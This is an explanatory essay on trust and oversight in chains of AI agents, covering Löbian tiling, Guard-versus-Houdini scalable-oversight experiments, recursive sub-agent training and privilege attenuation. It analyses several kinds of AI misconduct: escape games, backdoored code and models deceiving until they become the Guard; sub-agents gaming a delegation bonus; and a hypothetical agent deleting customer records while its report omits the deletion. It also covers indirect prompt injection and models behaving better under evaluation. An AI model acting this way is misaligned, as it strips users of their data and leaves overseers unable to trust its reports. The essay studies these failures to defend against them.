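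Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. Their example is one agent that keeps putting off pressing a button, but the paradox applies equally to a chain in which each agent delegates the job to the next. An agent restricted to the standard axioms of mathematics can't make the argument for delay, so it presses the button itself. Any way around the Löbian obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox. A deadline would help, because the last agent able to press the button in time could not leave it to anyone else.

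### Partial remedies and what they cost

One remedy gives each generation slightly weaker axioms than its creator. Let T0 be the standard axioms of mathematics. T1 adds the assurance that everything T0 proves is true, T2 adds the same assurance about T1, and so on. An agent that uses T7 can approve a successor that uses T6, which can approve one that uses T5. After seven rewrites the chain reaches T0 and stops. Starting with a higher number allows more generations, but even a trivial rewrite uses up one of them.

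*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* states that an agent can trust only an agent with a strictly weaker reasoning system. This is less of a problem than it seems for a human trying to build an AI, because "weaker" refers to what the system can prove in principle, not to how intelligent it is. AI2 could have weaker axioms than AI1 and still think faster, know more and find much better plans.

A second remedy allows an endless chain. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of formal systems that prove only true statements. Each system can prove that whatever the next one proves is true, but only for statements of a restricted form. The statements must be claims that something holds at every time, and a computer must be able to check each time separately. "The AI has not destroyed the world by time *t*" and "AI2 has not altered the customer records by time *t*", for every *t*, can both have this form.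 But "someone will eventually press the button" does not, because no amount of waiting could show it to be false.

This second remedy therefore suits limits better than open-ended goals. Fallenstein and Soares can fit some goals into the same form by making later rewards count for less. Suppose no reward exceeds 1, the first counts for a half, and each later one counts for half as much as the one before. Then all the rewards after the tenth step add up to less than 0.001. An agent can compare two plans to any precision by looking at enough early steps and assuming the best or worst possible rewards for the rest.

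The Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a self-improving program, rewrites itself only if it can prove that the rewrite is better than staying unchanged. But it can't prove that its present proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might happen to approve the best possible action, and no rewrite could improve on that. The machine therefore can't prove that any rewrite is better.

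Amin argues in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* that progress in verification and language models makes self-modifying programs worth revisiting. If every modification must carry a proof, engineers can prove properties of the whole system even though its parts change. As long as the proof checker stays the same, no generation has to prove its own proof system sound, so the Löbian obstacle need not arise. The obstacle could still arise if AI1 created an AI2 that ran elsewhere with its own checker, because AI1 would then have to trust proofs it never saw.

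The proof route doesn't require AI2 to be honest, since a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. But it does require AI1 to have an accurate mathematical description of the world and of what counts as good. If every generation inherits the same mistaken description, errors don't build up, but one error can undermine every proof in the chain. AI2 would also probably be a neural network, and *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that such networks are difficult to prove safe and that a proof may rest on too narrow a definition of safety.

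### Self-trust with probabilities

An agent that doesn't require certainty may escape the obstacle. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for reasoning with probabilities. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this to study agents that choose whatever they expect to be best. In the paper's terms, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't modify the other given the chance.

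Demski and colleagues first consider an agent that fixes its whole plan in advance. If rewards depend only on what the agent does and not on how it is built, any plan that includes self-modification has an equally good counterpart without it. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer modifying itself. But this result tells us little about trust, because the agent has left nothing for its later self to decide. They want results that respect what they call the Vingean Principle, under which the trusting agent may be unable to predict what the trusted one will do.

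An agent that decides one step at a time does have to trust its later self, and this can go wrong even when both want the same thing. In one example, an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and its memory of the first choice is erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks its other self is 80 per cent likely to press red, then red is worth $4 on average and green only $2, so it presses red. The agent would do better if it rewired itself to always press green.

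Demski and colleagues prove that a step-by-step agent has no reason to prefer self-modification if coordination failures like this one don't arise and several other assumptions hold. They assume that each modification changes only one other choice and doesn't force further modifications, which excludes almost anything one would call a successor. They also assume that the agent knows how good its other choice will be, or overestimates it, without knowing what the choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it.

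*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this last assumption. If there is a limit to how much the agent underrates its future choice, the benefit it sees in modifying itself has the same limit. For example, an agent that underrates its later self by 2 units might give up as much as 2 units to constrain it. This doesn't guarantee tiling, because an agent that never learns to judge itself better might always see some reason to modify itself.

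Demski and colleagues point out that an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was a good idea, because it will never have seen all the consequences. They hope to build on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them. It is designed to produce beliefs that no easily computed betting strategy can exploit. But its early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, and an attempt in 2023 to base decisions on it produced no tiling theorem. Fallenstein and Soares also report that an earlier probabilistic system fell into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems did, so using probabilities doesn't automatically avoid the problem.

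### A ladder of supervisors

Supervision doesn't require AI1 to prove anything. In nested scalable oversight, people start by having a trusted weak model oversee a somewhat stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, they trust the stronger model to oversee a still stronger one. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how often every step in such a sequence would succeed.

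"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" models oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to keep control, and a usually more capable Houdini, which tries to escape it. Both players have Elo scores, as in chess. Players with equal scores have even odds of winning, while a 200-point lead gives a player about a 76 per cent chance and a 400-point lead about 91 per cent.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They gave each model two more ratings in each game, one as Guard and one as Houdini. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was good enough to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model had mastered the game. Models that wrote programs to play a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

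The main experiments used four games, with up to 14 language models in each role. The success rates below are estimates for a ladder that starts 400 points below the target in general ability and uses the best number of steps.

| Game | What the Houdini tries to do | What the Guard tries to do | Whose play improves with general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Win a three-round debate, whichever side it has | Pick the correct side | The Guard's | 51.7% |
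| Mafia | Secretly eliminate the villagers | Find the killer and vote it out | Both, the Guard's faster | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Make a program fail on one chosen input but still pass its tests | Spot the change | Both, the Houdini's faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Prevent the escape | The Guard's | 9.4% |

The Debate figure is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Wargames shows that the Guard needs more than the ability to improve. When a Houdini's success hardly depends on its general ability, weak Houdinis are almost as hard to stop as strong ones, so intermediate steps can't help much.

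These are rough estimates. The weakest and strongest models tested were only 274 points apart, so a gap of 400 requires extending the fitted lines beyond the data. This matters a great deal for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest Houdinis tested won only about half their games against the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis did better because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no more likely to fool the Guard.

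The models are also well behind current ones, and the games are fairly artificial. In Wargames, each side submits five actions a turn to a narrator, another language model, which decides after five turns whether the AI has escaped. An AI that can describe a clever escape might not be able to carry it out.

### Choosing the number of steps

Splitting a gap into more steps makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game for both roles, and a Guard has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The target is 400 points above the first Guard.

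With one step, the Houdini's extra general ability cancels the Guard's advantage in the game, so oversight succeeds half the time. With two steps, each Guard faces a Houdini only 200 points above it in general ability and still has a 200-point advantage in the game. Each Guard therefore wins 76 per cent of the time, and both win about 57.7 per cent of the time (0.76 × 0.76).

| Number of steps | Guard's lead at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole ladder | Whole ladder without the initial advantage |
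|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% | 5.8% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% | 1.7% |

Two steps are best here. Even against a Houdini of equal general ability, a Guard with a 400-point advantage loses about one game in eleven, so adding ever smaller steps eventually lowers the overall chance of success. Without the advantage, a Guard never wins more than half the time, and every split lowers the chance of success. Splitting this gap in two helps only if the advantage is above about 174 points.

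The Guard's advantage matters much more than the number of steps. If it were 1,200 points instead of 400, one step would succeed 99.0 per cent of the time and two steps 99.4 per cent. Engels and colleagues show that for very large advantages, the best number of steps approaches the gap multiplied by 0.00576, or about two steps for a gap of 400 and nine for 1,500. They conclude that designers should look for oversight methods that favour the Guard from the start and in which greater ability helps the Guard more than the Houdini.

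A ladder of overseers also needs models at intermediate levels of capability. Dung and Mai list sudden jumps in capability among the conditions that could defeat several safety techniques at once. If developers went straight from one model to another 400 points stronger, there would be no model halfway between them to oversee the stronger one.

The risk also adds up if people have to repeat the whole process. Engels and colleagues consider the case in which any failure means losing control permanently. A ladder that worked 57.7 per cent of the time would more likely than not have failed by its second use. One that failed 1 per cent of the time would have about an even chance of having failed after 69 uses.

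### What a Guard's victory proves

In the calculation, a model that passes oversight becomes the next trusted Guard. But a Guard that wins at Mafia has only exposed a liar, which doesn't make the liar honest. If people discard the models that Guards catch and try others, how much they can trust the models that pass depends on how many candidates were honest to begin with.

Suppose half of 100 candidates are dishonest, honest ones always pass, and the Guard catches 76 per cent of the dishonest ones. Then 50 honest candidates and 12 dishonest ones pass, so about 19 per cent of the newly trusted models are dishonest. If only 10 of the 100 were dishonest, the figure would be less than 3 per cent. Training that makes most models honest therefore makes the ladder much safer. Goal misgeneralisation makes such training less reliable. Retraining a model each time the Guard catches it could also teach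 it to evade the Guard.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the Houdinis in these experiments deceived because they were instructed to. A model with its own reasons to deceive might behave well until it became the Guard, then let through whatever it chose. Debate also assumes that the two debaters oppose each other, but they might collude against the judge.

Multiplying the success rates is correct only if the steps succeed or fail independently. Engels and colleagues warn that dependence between real steps could make errors either compound or shrink. If four steps each succeed 90 per cent of the time, all four succeed about 66 per cent of the time when they are independent, but 90 per cent of the time when they always fail on the same occasions. Shared failures therefore raise the ladder's overall success rate.

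When several checks are run on the same AI and only one has to succeed, shared failures have the opposite effect, as with the three subordinates that always err together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many failure modes.

If independent Guards are available, adding a second one at each step may work better than adding more steps. In the two-step ladder, two independent Guards would both miss a Houdini about 5.8 per cent of the time. If either Guard can raise the alarm alone, the chance that the whole ladder succeeds would rise from 57.7 to about 89 per cent. If the second Guard were a copy of the first with the same blind spots, the chance would stay close to 57.7 per cent.

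### Weak teachers and human judges

A weaker supervisor can also train a stronger model instead of trying to catch it misbehaving. In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones. As Dung and Mai summarise the results, the strong model could outperform its supervisor, though not on every task. The effect was larger when the training encouraged the strong model to favour its own predictions, and when the researchers bridged the gap between the weak and strong models in several stages.

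This is encouraging for skills, but it is less clear that the method would work for limits. It is useful for a strong model to overrule its supervisor's factual mistakes, but dangerous for it to treat the supervisor's limits as mistakes too. Training a model to favor its own judgment over its teacher's might encourage both. The method also relies on the strong model behaving in training as it will later.

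Any chain in which weaker judges check stronger systems starts with a human. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people check a model that knows more than they do. In their first study, 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a version of GPT-4 that answered 75 per cent of them correctly. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

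In the second study, participants checked the model's long answers by searching online, and some also had research guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should compare any method of oversight with accepting what the model says. On the questions in the first study, a person who accepted every answer would have been right 75 per cent of the time.

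Some earlier results were more hopeful. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who continued beyond one exchange were significantly less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people relying on their own answers when they knew them and deferring to the model when they didn't. That works only while people know things the model doesn't, and Recchia and colleagues expect this advantage to shrink as models improve.

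## Delegation chains in deployed AI systems

Recchia and colleagues studied people who each checked a single model. In current products, that model may hand work to other agents. Coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex let a model start sub-agents. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists multi-agent orchestration as a test feature of GPT-5.6, which came out on July 9, 2026.

Anthropic's *Build an orchestration mode* explains how a developer can give a model standing consent to use parallel sub-agents throughout a session. When the mode is on, the model looks over each substantial request before dividing the work among sub-agents by default; otherwise, it needs consent to use them for each request. In agency law terms, standing consent authorizes AI1 to appoint sub-agents but doesn't define what each of them may do.

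### How a parent starts a child

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained models to delegate to copies of themselves. Their agent writes and runs short Python programs, which can call a function that starts a new copy of the model. The parent writes the child's goal and, for some tasks, attaches text to work on. The child starts with an empty context window and returns a result, which the parent's program can store, combine with other results or pass to another child.

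The parent agent decides how many child agents to start and whether to run them one after another or all at once. Child agents can start their own children, so a single request can produce a tree of agents. The depth of the tree and the number of steps each agent could take were limited.

The main advantage of this design is that each child starts with an empty context window. A parent can split among several children a document that is too long for it to read, and none of them needs the parent's history in its context. But a child knows nothing about the user's request except what the parent wrote down.

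Long delegation chains still appear mostly in research. In a comparison of existing systems, Gandhi and colleagues list Claude Code and Codex as having only one level of sub-agents. Their own agents delegated up to ten levels deep.

### Rewarding good delegation

Most such systems give a delegation tool to a model that nobody has trained to use it. Gandhi and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning and gave every agent in the tree its own reward:

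own success + λ × the share of its immediate children that succeeded.

The number λ sets how much delegation counts. If λ is 0.4, a parent that solves its task and has three successful children out of four gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.3.

The researchers also tried a bonus for the number of successful children. With a bonus of 0.4 per child, a parent that fails its own task but has three children succeed at trivial jobs gets 1.2, more than the 1 it would get for solving the task alone. The model started more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary jobs, and its success rate collapsed after 40 training steps. Training stayed stable when the bonus was based on the share of children that succeeded.

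Even a bonus based on the share still rewards some unnecessary delegation. A parent that could solve its task alone gets a reward of 1 if it does, but 1.4 if it first hands one trivial job to a child. Gandhi and colleagues set the bonus weight λ to zero for two of their three benchmarks and used the bonus only on the third, where the model at first delegated too little.

A child agent's reward depends on the sub-task as its parent wrote it, so a child can earn full reward even when the parent specified the wrong sub-task. Rewarding every agent for the success of the original task, which is what the user cares about, did worse in a test on a crafting game. Agents that shared the top agent's reward reached a success rate of 79 per cent, compared with 89 per cent for agents with their own rewards, probably because the overall result is a poor measure of any one child's work.

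Those figures also depend on how much each level counts in training. In a tree with one parent, four children and sixteen grandchildren, the grandchildren would dominate training if every agent counted equally. Gandhi and colleagues gave each level the same total weight, so the parent in this tree counts sixteen times as much as a grandchild. Without this weighting, the success rates fell from 89 to 75 per cent and from 79 to 61 per cent.

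None of these rewards has a separate term for the user's limits. A child agent that breaks a limit on its way to a correct answer gets the same reward as one that keeps it, unless whatever judges success detects the violation.

### When more agents mean fewer errors

Gandhi and colleagues compared their recursive agents with single agents they had also trained. The first benchmark is a crafting game in which the agent has to make an item from ingredients that it may first have to make from other ingredients. The second consists of questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, and the third consists of research questions that take several web searches to answer.

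| Task | Single agent | Recursive agents | Average time on tasks both solved (single, recursive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafting, small context window | 24% solved | 95% solved | 7 s, 10 s |
| Crafting, large context window | 73% solved | 96% solved | 36 s, 20 s |
| Long transcripts | Average score 0.20 | Average score 0.32 | 13 s, 175 s |
| Web research | 24% solved | 40% solved | 13 s, 233 s |

(For the transcripts, the comparison of times covers questions on which both scored above zero.)

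The small context window held about 8,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read. The large one had enough room for a single agent to finish any of the crafting tasks, but on the hardest tasks the single agent succeeded 20 per cent of the time and the recursive agents 88 per cent, so the gain came from more than extra memory. The researchers trained both kinds of agent only on medium tasks, and suggest that the recursive agents learned a way of dividing problems that also worked on bigger ones.

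An 88 per cent success rate is high for tasks with seven to nine levels of ingredients. If nine steps all had to succeed at the first attempt, each would need to work about 98.6 per cent of the time. But crafting tolerates failed attempts, because a parent agent can easily check whether it has the item it requested.

Errors do more harm in web research, because a wrong answer from one search can look just like a right one and mislead the next search. The recursive agents' advantage there was eight questions out of 50, which is weak evidence. Only 1.6 per cent of the child agents in web research ran at the same time as others, compared with 83.9 per cent in crafting.

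Splitting the transcripts raised the score, but the score still fell as the transcripts got longer. The recursive agents' average fell from 0.45 on transcripts of about 55,000 tokens to 0.25 on those of about 175,000, while the single agent's fell from 0.35 to 0.13.

Checking can make a chain of sub-tasks much more reliable. Suppose ten sub-tasks each build on the one before, and a child gets each one right 95 per cent of the time. Without checking, all ten come out right about 60 per cent of the time. If the parent catches four errors in five and has the child retry once, this rises to about 89 per cent. Shared blind spots would reduce this gain, as with other checks by copies of one model.

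These models were small (the larger had 30 billion parameters), and current systems would probably do better on the same tasks. The experiments also measure only whether agents got the right answer, so a system could score well on all three benchmarks and still drop every limit the user had set.

### One request through three levels

The user in the earlier example wants a faster website and no changes to customer records. AI1 has a login that can change anything in the database, because parts of the job require it. It finds that the order page is slow and starts AI2 to fix it, passing on the login but not the instruction to leave customer records alone. AI2 traces the delay to a table with four million rows, most of them years old, and starts AI3 to bring one query below 200 milliseconds. AI3 deletes the old rows, which are customer records, and reports that the query now takes 150 milliseconds.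 AI2 then reports that the page is fixed, and AI1 tells the user that the site is fast.

All three reports are true. The limit was lost at the first handover between AIs, and AI3 ended up with far more access than its job required. The deletion was then left out as reports passed back up the chain, because each agent answered only the question its parent had asked. None of this required an agent with bad goals. The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists a similar failure, in which an agent deletes files still in use because their names match the word "old".

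A stranger can also gain authority in such a chain. Suppose AI3 reads a customer comment in the database that contains an instruction to send the table to an outside address. If AI3 obeys, the customer has in effect become one of its principals. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Syed and colleagues explain that current language models do not reliably separate trusted instructions from other text. They cite a benchmark with 1,054 test cases in which attacks on a GPT-4-based agent succeeded about one time in four.

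GPT-4 is now an old model, but the risk depends on the number of agents as well as the success rate. If ten child agents each read a page containing such an attack, and each has a one in four chance of obeying it, the chance that at least one obeys is about 94 per cent. Dividing the reading among more child agents gives an attacker more attempts, unless they are harder to fool than that.

### Narrowing authority at each handover

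To prevent AI1's second mistake, passing on its whole login, Tomašev and colleagues propose a rule called privilege attenuation. An agent that delegates may pass on only the permissions that the sub-task requires. An attacker who takes over an agent at the far end of the chain can then do little damage.

This rule is stricter than saying that a child may not have more authority than its parent. The weaker rule would not have saved the customer records, because AI3 had the same access as AI1. Under the stricter rule, AI1 might have let AI2 read the orders table and change its index but not delete rows. Tomašev and colleagues want permissions to be that specific, covering individual operations as well as whole databases. For high-stakes work, an agent should get access only when it needs it and for the duration of the task, sometimes with a person's approval.

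They also suggest rules about which permissions an agent may grant. An agent may be competent to use a tool but unable to judge whether another agent can be trusted with it. In that case, it should ask an outside verifier before giving that agent access. If an agent starts behaving suspiciously, the system should immediately cancel its permissions and those further down the chain.

Attenuation has two weaknesses. First, someone has to translate the user's limit from a sentence into a permission before software can enforce it, which is easy for "do not delete customer records" and hard for "do not annoy our customers". Second, permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous in combination. If one child agent can read customer records and another can send email, together they can leak the records.

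An Internet-Draft by Sato addresses the second weakness. Internet-Drafts are working documents for the Internet Engineering Task Force, not agreed standards. Under Sato's rules, when an agent creates a sub-agent, the system records the sub-agent and the subset of tools it receives. Sub-agents of the same parent may not message each other directly and must send everything through the parent. This gives an auditor one place to look, but it makes the parent a bottleneck, and the record will be incomplete if sub-agents find another way to communicate.

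These records also help assign responsibility. If the user asks who deleted the rows, the answer might be AI3 because it ran the command, AI2 because it described the rows as the cause of the delay, or AI1 because it left out the limit. Tomašev and colleagues warn that without clear roles, responsibility spreads out until nobody has it. They want enforceable audit trails that attribute both successes and failures, partly because an observer who can't see how agents carried out their sub-tasks can't tell incompetence from malice. Ferreira adds that every agent should have an identifiable owner with the power to shut it down, whoever it is working for.

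An audit trail cannot restore the customer records, however, if nobody has a backup. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want irreversible actions handled more strictly. If a reversible sub-task fails, the parent can give it to another agent, but the chain should stop or call a person if the failed sub-task is irreversible and important. They also want parents to delegate only work whose outcome someone can verify. If a sub-task is too vague to check, the parent should divide it until the pieces are small enough to verify.

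This might have caught AI3's mistake, but only if the check covered the right thing. The requirement that the query take less than 200 milliseconds is verifiable, and AI3 met it despite the mistake.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* treats a Claude model that sends instructions to other Claude models as an operator or user for each of them. Whatever these sub-agents send back is a conversational input, like a search result or a shared document, not an instruction from a principal. Anthropic wants Claude to treat any instructions inside such inputs as information. If sub-agent AI2 reports that the next step is to run a clean-up script with administrator rights, AI1 should weigh that suggestion against what the user wanted.

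Authority therefore flows only downwards, which protects AI1 from a confused or hijacked child but does less to protect the user from AI1. Anthropic compares an operator to a fairly trusted employer and wants Claude to follow even unusual instructions if a legitimate business could plausibly have a reason for them. Claude should give less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm increases. Companies routinely delete old data, so AI3 could easily think its instructions allowed the deletion.

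A request can gain authority as it passes down the chain. By default, Claude gives operators somewhat more latitude than users, and operators cannot grant users more trust than the operators have themselves. But AI1 writes AI2's instructions, so it may be the operator in AI2's conversation. A user's request to AI1 could then reach AI2 as an operator's instruction. Unless AI1 says where the request came from, AI2 might allow something that AI1 should have refused.

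Anthropic tries to train its own limits into all its general-purpose Claude models, so AI1 can't remove them from AI2 by writing careless instructions. The user's limit exists only as text, and it survives only if every agent copies it. A chain of Claude models could therefore refuse quite reliably to help with a weapon but be quite unreliable at following the user's limit on customer records. How reliably the chain refuses also depends on which models are in it. Anthropic says the constitution does not fully fit some of its specialised models, and another company's model would have had different training.

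OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more weight on ranking. OpenAI tells its models to handle conflicts between its goals by following a clearly defined chain of command, which *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, but none of the changes named in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concerns sub-agents.

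Anthropic lists Claude's principals in rough order of trust but says the order is not a strict hierarchy. It generally prefers good judgement to fixed rules, though it concedes that rules are more predictable, make violations easier to identify and are harder to argue a model out of following. These advantages matter when a parent agent can't monitor the agents it creates.

A ranking of instructions can settle a conflict only when the child agent can see both instructions and knows who sent them. The user's limit outranks AI2's request, but AI3 sees no conflict because it never received the limit. An agent with good judgement might still hesitate before deleting millions of rows and ask whether anyone needs them. When a limit is lost in delegation, judgement is better protection than a ranking, as long as the agent has enough of it and its parent accepts questions.

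### Lost information and conflicting goals

AI3 deleted the records because it had no information about the limit. In an experiment by Gandhi and colleagues, the model received a bonus for each successful sub-agent and started needless ones because they raised its reward. Both count as agency loss, but a remedy for one can make the other worse.

The obvious remedy for lost information is to communicate more. AI1 could copy the user's limits word for word into the instructions of every agent it starts and require those agents to do the same. A 500-token list of limits would fill only about 6 per cent of even the small context window in Gandhi and colleagues' crafting experiments. Copying the whole conversation would defeat the purpose of starting an agent with a fresh context. Agents could also be required to report every irreversible action, whether or not the parent agent asked about it.

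Child agents also need to be able to question their instructions. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience between crew members can lead to errors. A senior person may assume that a junior one knows things they were never told, and the junior one may be afraid to ask. A parent agent can make the same assumption, and a child model trained to be agreeable may not object. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and ask when a request looks permissible but its context is unclear. However, each question delays the work, and a chain that refers every doubt to the user saves them little effort.

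More communication does not help if a child agent's goals conflict with the user's. The model that started needless sub-agents for a bonus did not lack information, and Gandhi and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the reward. Extra messages can also do harm, because agents can use them to coordinate on misleading the user. In these cases, designers need better rewards, checkers with no stake in the result, and fewer channels between agents that might collude.

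It isn't always clear which kind of failure has occurred. One test is to repeat the task on a copy of the database and give AI3 the missing information. If AI3 leaves the rows alone once it knows about the limit, the cause was probably lost information. If it still deletes them, or hides that it did, better instructions won't be enough. The test is imperfect because, as Tomašev and colleagues note, some models can detect an evaluation and may behave better during it.

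Narrow permissions work whether AI3 is ignorant or disloyal. If it can't delete rows, it will leave the customer records in place. But permissions can only block actions, so they can't make AI3 report honestly on what it did with the access it had.
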